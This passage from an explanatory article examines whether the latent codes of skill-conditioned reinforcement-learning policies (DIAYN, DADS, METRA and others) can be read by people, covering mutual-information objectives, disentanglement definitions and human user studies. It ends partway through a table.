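# Can skills be read from their latent codes? Interpretability and disentanglement in learned policies

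## Skills, policies and latent codes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot or a video game character. It usually produces one controller for one task. Since about 2016, researchers have also trained controllers that can behave in many ways and take an extra input, called a latent code, that selects the behaviour. For example, a simulated robot might run forward with one code and turn or do a flip with another. Training assigns the behaviours to codes, and no one names them. The interpretability question is whether someone can tell from the code what the controller will do. Much of the work on this question concerns "disentangled" codes, whose parts are separate from one another in one of several senses, and whether these codes are easier to read.

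### Policies with a second input

At each step, a controller receives a state s, a list of numbers describing the situation, and returns an action a. The policy is the rule for choosing that action, written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (Cui, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. Fifty times a second, the policy takes in 45 numbers (the body's velocity and tilt, the angles and speeds of the joints, the previous action) and returns twelve, one adjustment to the target angle of each joint. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. Ordinarily, a person writes a reward function that scores each step, and training changes the policy to increase the total score.

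A skill-conditioned policy, π(a|s,z), takes a latent code z (also called a skill latent) as input along with the state s. In the simplest design, z is appended to the state. The code can be a category, such as a number from 1 to 100, or a vector of real numbers. A skill is what the policy does while z stays fixed, as *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) defines it. All the skills share one network, so an update that improves one can alter the others.

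During training, the program draws a code z from a prior distribution p(z) and keeps it for the whole episode. Researchers usually choose this distribution in advance, making all categories equally likely or using a standard normal distribution for vectors. After training, a person or a higher-level controller picks the code and may change it more than once per episode. In one test by Eysenbach and colleagues, the higher-level controller chose a new skill every 100 steps for a simulated four-legged "ant" and every 10 steps for a "cheetah" running over hurdles. In each case, z represents a stretch of behaviour rather than a single movement.

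Fixing the prior matters. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), an early method (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), lets the prior change during training. Eysenbach and colleagues found that VIC soon sampled only a handful of skills, because the more distinctive ones were sampled more often and so got most of the training. One exception to the fixed prior is *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues), which learns a prior in which a category specifies a cluster of behaviours and a vector specifies a behaviour within that cluster.

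The codes z have "no intrinsic meaning prior to training" (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*). Skill 17, for example, is whichever behaviour training happened to attach to that number.

### Entropy and mutual information

Most of these methods rest on one quantity from information theory. The entropy of the code, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures in bits how uncertain someone is about z before seeing anything. For four equally likely codes it is 2 bits, the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The conditional entropy H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing one state. Mutual information is the difference:

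I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

If four skills each keep to their own quarter of a room, any state reveals the code, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits. If codes 1 and 2 instead produce the same behaviour, and so do codes 3 and 4, a state narrows the code down to two equally likely candidates. H(Z|S) is then 1 bit, and the mutual information falls to 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The controller still accepts four codes but has only two distinct skills.

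Gregor and colleagues count skills in the same way. They imagine an agent with three options (their word for skills), two of which always end in the same state, and conclude that it really has only two skills. Drawing the three options equally often gives 0.92 bits, while drawing the one with a different end state half the time gives exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(S) − H(S|Z), the variety of states overall minus the variety within a skill. It cannot exceed H(Z), and skills can reach that maximum even if the agent never moves. If each quarter of the room has eight positions and each skill visits those in its own quarter evenly, mutual information is 5 − 3 = 2 bits. If each skill instead keeps the agent on a single spot, and the four spots are next to each other, it is still 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

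### How DIAYN learns skills

The method of Eysenbach and colleagues, DIAYN for short, trains a skill-conditioned policy with no task reward at all. It aims to make I(S;Z) large. A uniform prior already makes H(Z) as large as it can be, so what remains is to lower H(Z|S), that is, to make the code easy to infer from the states. An exact calculation would need the true probability of each code given each state, which nobody has. DIAYN substitutes a discriminator q(z|s), a network that learns to guess the code from a state. Training repeats three steps:

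1. Draw a code z from the prior and run the policy with it for an episode.
2. Train the discriminator on the states that the policy visited, with z as the right answer.
3. Give the policy the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z) at each of those states, and update it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

With four skills, p(z) is 1/4. The reward is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits in a state where the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 1, 1 bit where it splits the probability equally between the right code and one other, and zero where it does no better than chance. (Eysenbach and colleagues use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) On average the reward cannot exceed the true mutual information. If the four skills never overlap but an imperfect discriminator gives the right code a probability of only 0.8, the average is 1.68 bits, while the true value is 2. The policy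 and discriminator are therefore both trained to increase the same lower bound, unlike the opponents in adversarial training, and a high average reward on fresh trajectories is evidence that the codes control the states.

Two design choices add something to this. The discriminator sees states and not actions, because some actions leave no visible trace: an onlooker cannot tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup that does not move. The full objective also includes the entropy of the actions,

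H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z),

with a weight of 0.1 on the last term in practice. A skill that acts randomly needs space around it, or its random steps will carry it into states that belong to another skill. The term is there to push skills apart.

In simulation, the method produced a striking range of skills without being given a task. The cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, flip and fall over. The ant learned to jump and walk along various curves, but never in a straight line.

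### Distinguishable is all the discriminator's reward requires

The discriminator gives a high reward whenever it can tell the skills apart, for whatever reason. Eysenbach and colleagues note that "a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable", and such a difference need not be meaningful to a person. They also work out the best solution for two skills on a square grid. Without the action-entropy term, splitting the grid into top and bottom halves is optimal, but splitting it into left and right halves is equally good, so the objective doesn't favour the division a person would have picked.

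Cui and colleagues met this problem in practice when they trained 100 discrete codes for a simulated quadruped, using a single DIAYN-style discriminator that saw the robot's full motion, including joint angles. The reward rose faster than in any other variant they tried, but most of the skills stood still in different poses. The skills covered 22.2% of the range of velocities, turning rates and tilts, compared with 42.9% when the discriminator saw only velocities and turning rates. This measure leaves out joint angles and so gives no direct credit for a new pose, but a set of skills that mostly stand still is a poor repertoire for a walking robot. Using three separate discriminators, one for velocities, one for tilt and one for the joints, raised coverage to 58.7%.

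Achiam and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated toddler with 35 action dimensions. Their method struggled to learn more than a handful of behaviours, and those looked extremely unnatural. They concluded that agents in complex environments can encode z trivially, for example by dividing a narrow region of states among the codes.

Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) found in *Explore, Discover and Learn* that the reward also gives the policy no reason to explore. With N skills and perfect estimates, the reward can reach log N in a familiar state but is 0 in a state that no skill has visited. In their maze, most skills learned with the existing methods covered different parts of the first room and never left it.

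A person chooses what the discriminator sees, and that choice determines which differences can end up in the code.

### Code first or trajectory first

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2021) sorts skill-discovery methods by whether the latent code or the behaviour comes first. In "latent-first" methods, the program draws a code z and the policy then produces a trajectory from it. VIC, DIAYN, VALOR and DADS all work this way, and they differ mainly in which part of the trajectory has to depend on the code.

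VIC infers the code from the final state, DIAYN from every state, and VALOR, the method of Achiam and colleagues, from eleven evenly spaced snapshots of the whole trajectory. VALOR's discriminator receives only the changes between snapshots, so it can't distinguish two ways of standing still, and neither earns a reward. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS; Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and the code, rather than to guess the code. The policy earns reward when that prediction is accurate and when other codes would have made the same outcome unlikely. Of the four objectives, this is the closest to what a human reader wants, since it directly rewards skills with predictable effects. But the predictions come from a neural network, and a mapping that is easy for a network to learn may still be opaque to a person.

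Trajectory-first methods compress existing behaviour into codes, usually with a variational autoencoder. An encoder network turns the data into a short code, a decoder network rebuilds the data from it, and a penalty keeps the codes close to the prior. SeCTAR trains a separate policy to gather varied trajectories and encodes those, while OPAL starts from a fixed set of recordings. EDL, the method of Campos and colleagues, is only a partial fit for this group because it encodes single states instead of trajectories. It first collects states from all over the environment, then learns codes for them and trains a policy to reach the states that the decoder associates with each code. This removes the problem in the maze because the states to cover no longer depend on what the policy already does.

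Kim and colleagues, whose own bottleneck option learning belongs to this second group, argue that its encoders favour disentangled codes. But with this order, the codes also inherit the faults of the data. Anakewat, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, encode recorded segments of 20 steps. They warn that when recordings mix good attempts with failures and noise, distinct codes can lead to indistinguishable behaviours, which is the same problem as in the merged pairs, reached from the other direction.

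In 2025 and 2026, the leading methods for discovering skills without data or rewards include METRA, which rewards movement in the direction z through a learned map of the states, and the related contrastive successor features. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) build on METRA and compare their method with both. DIAYN-style discriminators are still used, for example by Cui and colleagues on a quadruped. Humanoid controllers such as *BFM-Zero* (2025) and *P-BFM* (2026) use forward-backward representations, which learn a family of policies indexed by z, together with a formula that converts a reward function into a code.

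### Why a person would want to read the code

The most immediate reason to read skills from their codes is to choose one. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that people could select among learned skills, and that game designers and animators might use them to control characters. Cui and colleagues chose discrete codes partly for "easier human access". A person can try 100 codes in about 33 minutes, at 20 seconds each. But a vector of ten components with only ten settings each has ten billion combinations, which is too many to try, so a person can choose among them only if the behaviour changes with the code in some regular way.

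Another reason to read latent codes is to predict what a robot is about to do. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that forces at a robot's joints are very hard to interpret, whereas a person can follow and correct a plan such as "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor". They add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. A plan written in codes helps only if each code reliably produces the behaviour the person expects.

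Reliability matters most when someone wants to check a skill before a real robot runs it. Park and colleagues took a policy trained with METRA from a single starting point in simulation and ran it from other starting points. The same z then produced different paths. They also show that the behaviour a given z produces changes during training. Someone who watches a skill once in simulation and labels it "walks forward" has therefore checked only one version of the network from one starting point, and the label may be wrong for the deployed robot.

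## What it means to read behaviour from a latent code

Kim and colleagues describe their skills as more interpretable, using a definition from *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models* (Adel, Ghahramani and Weller, 2018), which defines interpretability as "a simple relationship to something we can understand". Adel and colleagues worked with images. Their latent is a short vector describing a picture, and the things people understand are attributes such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. For a controller, the attributes are properties of behaviour, such as speed or heading.

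Under the definition, a person who knows the latent code must be able to predict the behaviour reliably. The rule they use to predict it must be simple enough to learn from a few examples, and it must describe the behaviour in terms they already understand.

A code can meet two of these demands and fail the third. If a code sets the speed on nine runs out of ten and does something unrelated on the tenth, the rule is simple and familiar but unreliable. A table of a thousand unrelated entries can be perfectly reliable and written in plain English, but it is too long to remember. If a dimension of the code sets a fixed weighted sum of twelve joint velocities, the rule is reliable and simple, but few people could picture the motion.

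### Scoring the relationship

Adel and colleagues turn their definition into a score. It needs a set of test examples for which someone has recorded the attributes.

1. For each attribute, find the one latent dimension that has the highest mutual information with it.
2. Predict the attribute from that dimension alone with a linear model, and note the probability that the model gives to the true value in each test example.
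3. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities, then combine the totals for all the attributes.

Suppose a policy's latent code has three dimensions and the attribute is whether the robot moves slowly or fast. The dimensions carry 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 bits of information about speed, so the score uses the second. On four test runs, the linear model assigns the correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score of −0.89, the same as if the model had assigned 0.80 every time. A perfect model would score 0, and guessing with a probability of 0.5 each time would score −2.77.

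Each demand has a counterpart here. The probabilities measure reliability, the restriction to one dimension and a linear model stands in for simplicity, and a person supplies the familiar terms by choosing the attributes. The restriction is crude, though. If a policy stores its heading as a sine in one dimension and a cosine in another, the two together fix the heading exactly, but neither does well alone. The score also allows the same dimension to win for two attributes, so a dial that always changes speed and body height together can do well on both. (Separability, which concerns information shared between dimensions, is a different property.)

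Adel and colleagues' two methods scored 95.2% and 89.8% on handwritten digits, compared with 83.3% for InfoGAN, an earlier image generator. The comparison is loose because the researchers used InfoGAN's own style variables as the attributes for that model. The scores also come from a classifier, so they do not measure how well people would do.

### A lens for an existing latent

One of these methods, which Adel and colleagues call an interpretable lens, makes a latent readable after the original model has been trained. The lens passes the old latent z through a chain of transformations that each bend the space a little, producing a new latent z\*. Training the lens adjusts the chain until the labelled attributes depend linearly on z\*. Only a small part of the data needs labels, because the method infers the missing ones.

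Every transformation in the chain is invertible, so running the chain backwards recovers z. The lens loses no information, and the original model is unchanged. The paper's other method trains for readability and accurate image reconstruction at the same time, which makes the reconstructions somewhat less accurate. On photographs of house numbers, its log-likelihood on unseen images (a measure of fit, where higher is better) was −194.8, compared with −189.5 for the lens.

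Adel and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as a future possibility, but a lens could also be applied to a skill-conditioned policy. A person would set z\*, the inverted lens would convert it to z, and the policy would run with z as before. Labels such as speed are very easy to obtain in a simulator. The lens could disentangle a code in which each value of z consistently produces the same behaviour, but if one value of z leads to several behaviours, so does the matching value of z\*.

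### Eight codes and eight headings

Mutual information does not measure simplicity, as a small example makes clear. A robot has eight codes, and each makes it walk in one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Here are two ways to assign the headings:

| Code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
| Shuffled | 135° | 0° | 270° | 45° | 315° | 180° | 90° | 225° |

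A reader who knows the headings are in order can try codes 0 and 1 and infer the other six. With the shuffled assignment, the reader needs the whole table, because trying two codes gives almost no information about code 5.

The mutual information between code and heading is the same in both rows. Eight equally likely codes have an entropy of 3 bits, and each heading belongs to exactly one code, so seeing the heading leaves no uncertainty about the code. The mutual information is therefore 3 − 0 = 3 bits. A shuffle is an invertible transformation, and *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) states that mutual information does not change under any such transformation.

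There are 40,320 ways to assign eight headings to eight codes, and a discriminator can reward all of them equally. Only 16 of them, or one in 2,520, follow the circle in order (eight starting headings, two directions). A reader needs 15.3 bits to identify the right assignment among all 40,320, but only 4 bits if it is known to be one of the 16. This information about the mapping is separate from the 3 bits a code gives about the heading once the mapping is known. DIAYN's codes are categories with no order among them, so one should expect a shuffled table. Codes made of real numbers are more likely to follow the order of the headings, because neural networks tend to respond smoothly to small changes in their input.

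A straight-line fit does distinguish the two rows. R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, is 1 for the ordered row and 0.08 for the shuffled one. But a rule can be simple without being linear. If the ordered row started at 180° and wrapped round through 0°, R² would fall to 0.27, although a person would find the rule just as easy.

The most linear code may be a poor one for control. In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) trained codes for moving a simulated robot arm along a wave. Principal component analysis, a linear method, gave the most linear relationship between code and movement, with an R² of 0.99. Two neural networks that also took the arm's current state into account had R² values of 0.94 and 0.95. But the linear method's error in reproducing the demonstrated actions was about 73 times that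 of one network and 27 times that of the other.

### Cases that strain the definition

A policy's actions depend on the state as well as the code, so one code can produce different behaviour from different starting states. Suppose code A sends a robot north from the left-hand room and south from the right-hand room, and code B does the reverse. If both rooms are equally likely, the code alone carries 0 bits about the direction. For someone who also knows the room, it carries 1 bit, which is enough to determine the direction. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) conditions mutual information on the starting state in this way. The codes are fully informative by that measure, but a reader has to know the direction for each of the four pairs of code and room, instead of one direction for each of the two codes.

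In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a code's effect can depend on the state of the agent, a simulated humanoid that learned to box against earlier versions of itself. From an ordinary standing posture, its codes produce walking, guarding and punching. Switching from skill 5 to skill 2 makes it lean backwards, and switching back to skill 5 from that position produces an unusually strong punch. Rho and colleagues suggest dividing the states into a few regimes, within which each code keeps a fairly predictable meaning, but they accept that too many regimes would make the controller hard to understand.

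Sometimes a better description removes the problem. In the same study's air-hockey game, each code moves a robot arm to one region of the table and holds it there. A label for such a code is reliable if it names the destination rather than the direction of travel, which depends on where the arm started.

Losey and colleagues set a weaker condition, consistency, which requires the same code to have similar effects in nearby states, within a set tolerance. A code can meet this condition everywhere and still have completely different effects at opposite ends of a room, because small changes between nearby states can add up.

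If a policy ignores its code and moves at random, "it moves at random, whatever the code" is a reliable, simple and familiar description, even though the code has no effect on the behaviour. Any test of reading therefore needs a baseline that measures how well someone could predict the behaviour without seeing the code. If 90 out of 100 skills stand still, a person who always answers "it stands still" is right 90% of the time.

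A policy can also be random within limits that the code sets. Suppose code 1 keeps the robot wandering evenly over eight positions in one room, and code 2 does the same in another room. The reader's uncertainty about the robot's position is 4 bits without the code and 3 bits with it. With the code, the reader can predict the room perfectly but can only guess the position within it, so whether the code is readable depends on whether the reader cares about the room or the exact position.

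Behaviour can also jump while the code varies smoothly. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left when z is 0.4 and on the right when z is 0.6. The policy switches sides somewhere in between, so a reader who interpolates would wrongly expect the robot to walk straight into the obstacle at 0.5. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Sanchez and Losey, 2024), which lets users set a robot's style with a slider or a map, requires monotonicity: moving the slider one way must never move the style back the other way. This jump satisfies that condition, and a reader who knows where the switch is can predict that the robot will go left below it and right above it. With one dimension, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the interval that contains the switch locates it to within 1% of the range in seven tests. With ten dimensions the boundary is a surface, and no such search is practical.

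A code's effect may also appear late. Two codes might drive a robot along the same path for eight seconds, then turn it left or right for the last two. A reader who has watched both runs to the end can predict the turn from the code, but one who stopped after five seconds would conclude that the codes have the same effect. A single state drawn at random carries only 0.2 bits about the code, because only a fifth of the states reveal which code was used, while the final state carries the full 1 bit. A method like DIAYN, which rewards every state, would therefore push the two paths apart earlier, whereas VIC uses only the final state and would not.

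### Predicting the behaviour and guessing the code

Someone who watches the robot without knowing the code has the reverse problem, and for the first eight seconds can only guess which turn is coming. Research on robots that work near people calls the two situations predictability and legibility. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) defines predictability as P(ξ|g), the probability of a trajectory ξ given a known goal g, and legibility as P(g|ξ), the probability of the goal given the trajectory. If the code z replaces the goal, reading a code means estimating P(ξ|z). A discriminator estimates P(z|ξ), or P(z|s) for a single state s.

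*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a formula for legibility that averages the probability an observer assigns to the true goal over time, with more weight on early moments. In the late-turn example, that probability is 0.5 for eight seconds and then 1. If the weights fall linearly to zero at ten seconds, the legibility is 0.52, barely above chance, even though anyone who knows the codes can predict the whole run.

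Legibility and predictability can conflict. When a robot reaches for one of two neighbouring cups, people expect a straight path, but that path leaves them unsure which cup the robot will take. An early swerve shows them which cup but makes the path less expected. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) concludes more generally that exaggerated motion can raise legibility while lowering predictability.

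A good discriminator doesn't guarantee that behaviour can be predicted well from the code. Mutual information is symmetric, but the uncertainty that remains can differ between the two directions. In the two-room example, a discriminator identifies the code from any position with 100% accuracy, yet someone who knows the code still faces 3 bits of uncertainty about the position. Conversely, if two codes both make the robot walk straight ahead at the same speed, a reader can predict the behaviour perfectly from either code, but the discriminator can't tell the two codes apart better than chance.

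A discriminator can also rely on differences that mean little to a person. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) gives the example of the simulated ant's joint angles. High discriminator accuracy is therefore good evidence that the codes change the behaviour, but weak evidence that a person could describe the change.

DADS goes from code to behaviour, as a reader of the code would, but Kim and colleagues see a drawback in its lack of an explicit mapping from states back to codes.

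### Studies with human readers

The most direct test would give people a code they have not tried and ask them what the robot will do. None of the studies below did this with a skill-conditioned policy. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024) asked 22 people to predict a robot's next movements, and their answers appeared to match behaviours decoded from a learned latent. But the participants had watched the robot move and never saw a code. In the other studies, people choose or adjust a code to get a result they want, and they may succeed by trial and error rather than by reading the code.

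The best evidence that separates these two ways of working comes from images and curves. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people five sliders, one for each latent dimension, and asked them to turn one picture into another. In one set, each slider controlled one property of a white shape: its type, size, rotation, or horizontal or vertical position. In a second set, learned by a plain autoencoder, each slider changed several properties at once. A third set came from a variational autoencoder, which separates the properties partially. Fifteen online workers tried to match five pictures with each set. They completed 75% of the matches with the one-property sliders, 51% with the variational autoencoder's and 15% with the plain autoencoder's.

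Ross and colleagues also asked people to think aloud. On the first question, one participant identified what all five sliders did when each controlled a single property. When participants could not understand the sliders, they moved them and watched whether the match improved. This strategy needs no understanding of the sliders, and one participant said it left enough attention to hold a conversation.

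They also tried the reverse task, in which people saw a picture or curve and guessed whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. This discriminative task turned out to be a poor measure of understanding. For curves made of a line plus a wave, people who could compare the curve with sorted examples were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder but only 65% with the dimensions that had clear meanings. They matched by eye without working out what the dimension did. Some well-defined dimensions were almost impossible to guess, because a rotation near 0° looks the same as one near 360°.

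Nemlekar and colleagues ran the closest equivalent with a real robot. Their system learns from demonstrations, with labels only for the extremes of each style, and keeps the style code separate from the task. In the first study, 14 people used a slider to set how far a robot arm stayed from their body. They practised with a simulated preview on two tasks, handing over a plate and placing a cup. The third task, pouring coffee, had no preview, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the slider. They needed significantly fewer attempts to hit the target distance with this system than with an earlier method, SeGMA. SeGMA's codes were less consistent across tasks, and five participants complained about this inconsistency. The final errors did not differ significantly, so the study is evidence that people learned the code faster but not that they set the distance more precisely.

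They then gave people a square map for setting a simulated car's speed and following distance, and compared it with a system that repeatedly asks people which of two drives they prefer. Ten people without practice averaged 6.1 clicks per target on the map and 7.2 answers with the alternative, a difference that could easily be chance. After ten minutes of practice with each, ten other people averaged 2.1 clicks and 3.9 answers, a significant difference. During practice, many tried two to four points to learn the map's layout, then picked a likely point and adjusted it towards the target, as a reader would use the ordered headings. Participants could tell which way to move but not how far, and some asked for a linear scale and labelled axes.

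With continuous control, people can correct mistakes as they go. In the first study by Losey and colleagues, ten people practised for up to five minutes, then used a joystick to set the latent code and guide a robot arm to a piece of food. They succeeded in 44 of 50 trials. In the second, eleven people prepared ingredients for a simplified apple pie. They finished faster than with a standard interface that controls the position and angle of the gripper, but they did not clearly prefer the learned codes or rate them as more consistent. They also had help, since the researchers had aligned the latent dimensions with the joystick by hand and supplied a sheet that labelled the directions. The codes became erratic away from the demonstrated movements. One person turned the arm upside down while trying to pour flour and could not bring it back.

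People seem to learn such codes quickly when the codes work. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), one of two disabled participants was unsure at first what the joystick directions meant but found them "really, really intuitive" after a minute or two.

Rho and colleagues' study is the closest to skill discovery because it tested skills learned by reinforcement learning. They gave people five or six codes as buttons. To keep each button's meaning steady, they hid the opponent from both the low-level policy and the discriminator during training. Five people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, practised for at most five minutes, then steered a simulated ant or humanoid through mazes and pushed a cube. They succeeded in at least 84% of trials on every task. But they watched the robot from above and could change the code at any moment, so the result shows that people can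 use the skills, not how well they can predict them. No one tried the skills from DIAYN, DADS or METRA for comparison. Instead, a language model described videos of each skill, and on the ant and the humanoid the descriptions differed about twice as much as those for the best rival method. This measures how distinct the skills look to a model, which again is closer to guessing the code from the behaviour than to predicting the behaviour.

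The rules of a game shaped the codes in Rho and colleagues' study, and demonstrations shaped those in Losey and colleagues' work. People have had a harder time with codes learned without either. *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021) compared such codes with a standard control interface and found no significant difference in people's ratings of the two. The robot sometimes did things that participants did not want. *LAMS* (2025), a later paper on controlling robots with a joystick, quotes the finding that users "were confused when the unsupervised robot learned unexpected behaviors".

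## What disentanglement means for a policy

In the slider study by Ross and colleagues, people did far better when each slider changed one property of a picture than when each changed several. Work on disentanglement aims for latent codes that behave like the one-property sliders. But researchers use "disentanglement" to mean several different things, some of which do little to help a person read a code. The most precise definitions come from research on images.

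### Three properties of a latent

In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) divide disentanglement into three properties. They write x for an image and z_i for one dimension of the latent an encoder computes from it. For a policy, x becomes the states a robot visits. Suppose a walking robot has a code with two dimensions, where z₁ has four equally likely settings, one for each of four speeds, and z₂ has eight equally likely settings, one for each of eight headings.

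Informativeness is the mutual information I(x;z_i). The robot's velocity reveals both settings, so the informativeness of z₁ is 2 bits and that of z₂ is 3 bits. A dimension that the policy ignores has an informativeness of 0.

Separability means that two dimensions share no information about x. The amounts that each carries alone must add up to what the two carry together:

I(x;z₁) + I(x;z₂) − I(x;z₁,z₂) = 0

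For the robot this is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. If z₂ were a copy of z₁, the result would be 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits of shared information. A stricter version, full separability or independence, requires I(z_i;z_≠i) = 0, where z_≠i is all the other dimensions. The dimensions then share no information, whether or not it concerns x.

Factor match connects a dimension to a factor y_k that a person has named:

I(z_i;y_k) = H(z_i) = H(y_k)

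For z₁ and speed, all three quantities are 2 bits. The condition holds when settings and factor values match one to one. A looser version only requires H(y_k|z_i) = 0. If z₁ had eight settings, two for each speed, a reader could still tell the speed from it, but the extra bit would control something else, such as gait. Do and Tran call this property "interpretability", which overstates it, since the condition doesn't require the relationship to be simple.

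Under one definition, a dimension is fully disentangled with respect to a factor if it is independent of the other dimensions and matches the factor. A group of dimensions can also qualify, so a heading stored as its sine and cosine may count as one unit.

In 2018, Higgins and colleagues proposed another definition based on group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. In Do and Tran's summary, a latent is disentangled if it splits into independent parts and each kind of transformation affects only one of them. For example, turning a robot on the spot should change the part for heading but not the part for position. Do and Tran find this close to their own definition but less convenient for designing models and scores.

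### From a fixed dataset to a policy

An image encoder is trained on a fixed dataset, but a policy produces its own data, so training changes the states used in the definitions. A code can therefore match a factor perfectly even when the policy has learned very few skills. For example, if a robot only walks north or south, a one-bit code matches its heading perfectly, because all three quantities in the condition are 1 bit.

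Independence is also much easier to achieve. An encoder has to learn to produce independent dimensions, but the designer of a skill-conditioned policy can draw each dimension separately from the prior, so the dimensions are independent before the policy has learned anything. They can't duplicate each other, but the effect of one can still depend on the other. Suppose a robot turns left when two binary dimensions are equal and right when they differ. Each dimension alone carries 0 bits about the turn, and together they carry 1 bit, so the separability sum is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The negative value has a fairly clear meaning here, though Do and Tran describe the meaning of such values as elusive. Knowing only one of the dimensions doesn't help a reader predict the turn.

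The effects of a code also build up over time. Suppose one dimension sets a robot's speed to 1 or 2 metres per second and the other sets its heading to east or north, so each dimension matches its factor exactly. After ten seconds, the robot is 10 or 20 metres east or north of where it started. Its eastward position carries 1 bit of information about the heading and half a bit about the speed. The code is therefore disentangled with respect to speed and heading but entangled with respect to the two position coordinates.

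Physics can also make a perfect score impossible. Suppose a robot can walk slowly or fast, and straight or in a tight curve, but falls if it takes the curve fast. If it uses the three remaining combinations equally often, speed and path share 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.251 bits. Two dimensions that matched these factors exactly would also share 0.251 bits, so they could not be independent. If the program draws the dimensions independently, a quarter of the codes specify a fast, tight curve. The policy must slow down or widen the curve, so at least one dimension no longer matches its factor.

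Do and Tran note the same problem in photographs, where beards and short hair tend to occur together. They recommend isolating the factors and learning one at a time. More varied photographs could weaken that correlation, but if a mechanical limit causes the correlation in a policy's behavior, more practice won't remove it.

### Four uses of the word

In work on policies, "disentangled" can describe any of these:

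- Dimensions of a code that share no information about the states. Kim and colleagues use the word in this way and measure it with scores called SEPIN and WSEPIN.
- Components of a code that each move one part of the state, such as one arm of a two-armed robot, which is the aim of a method called DUSDi.
- Whole skills that an observer can tell apart from the states they visit.
- Neurons inside a controller that each track one behaviour, such as braking.

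A controller can have one of these properties without the others. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which the skills are distinct but the dimensions are not. Programmers usually feed a category to a network as a list with a single 1, so skill 3 of 4 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). Any three entries determine the fourth. A score that measures what each entry adds once the others are known is therefore always zero, even if the agent stays in a different room for each skill.

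Yang and colleagues also argue that a method can raise such dimension-level scores by optimising the latent space alone, regardless of which states the skills visit. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because the information one dimension adds can't exceed I(S;Z), which is zero if every code produces the same behaviour. But they are right that well-organised dimensions don't guarantee a varied set of skills.

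### The geometry of distinct skills

DIAYN and similar methods maximise mutual information to make whole skills distinct. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows which skills this objective favours. It represents each policy by its state distribution, the share of time the policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. With only three states, A, B and C, every distribution is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for spending all the time in one state.

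The robot's dynamics usually rule out part of the triangle. If the robot can achieve two distributions, some policy also achieves any mixture of them, so the achievable region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. If a task assigns a fixed reward to each state, at least one of the polytope's corners, or vertices, is optimal for that task, and every vertex is optimal for some task. An ideal repertoire would have a skill at each vertex. Eysenbach and colleagues call finding the smallest such repertoire the vertex discovery problem.

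Mutual information only partly leads there. It can be written as

I(S;Z) = Σ p(z) D_KL(p(S|z) ‖ p(S))

where p(S) is the average state distribution of all the skills. The KL divergence, D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. To maximise the sum, an algorithm should give probability only to the policies that are farthest from the average. The resulting skills all sit at vertices with the same divergence from the average, as if on a circle around it. (The circle is a figure of speech, since KL divergence is not a true distance.) A vertex closer to the average gets no skill, no matter how many codes there are. Beyond a certain number, extra codes just duplicate existing skills.

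Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average state distribution of the skills is the best worst-case starting point for learning an unknown task, if the learner adapts by an idealised procedure. Yang and colleagues object that most practical methods start from one of the learned skills rather than from their average, so the result doesn't explain why those methods work.

### How near-duplicates survive

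More than one set of skills can reach the maximum mutual information. In an example by Yang and colleagues, five vertices lie on one circle in a world with three states. Three well-spaced vertices reach the maximum, but so do three vertices with two close together.

Here is a version with numbers. Each entry gives the percentages of time that a skill spends in states A, B and C.

| Set | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 |
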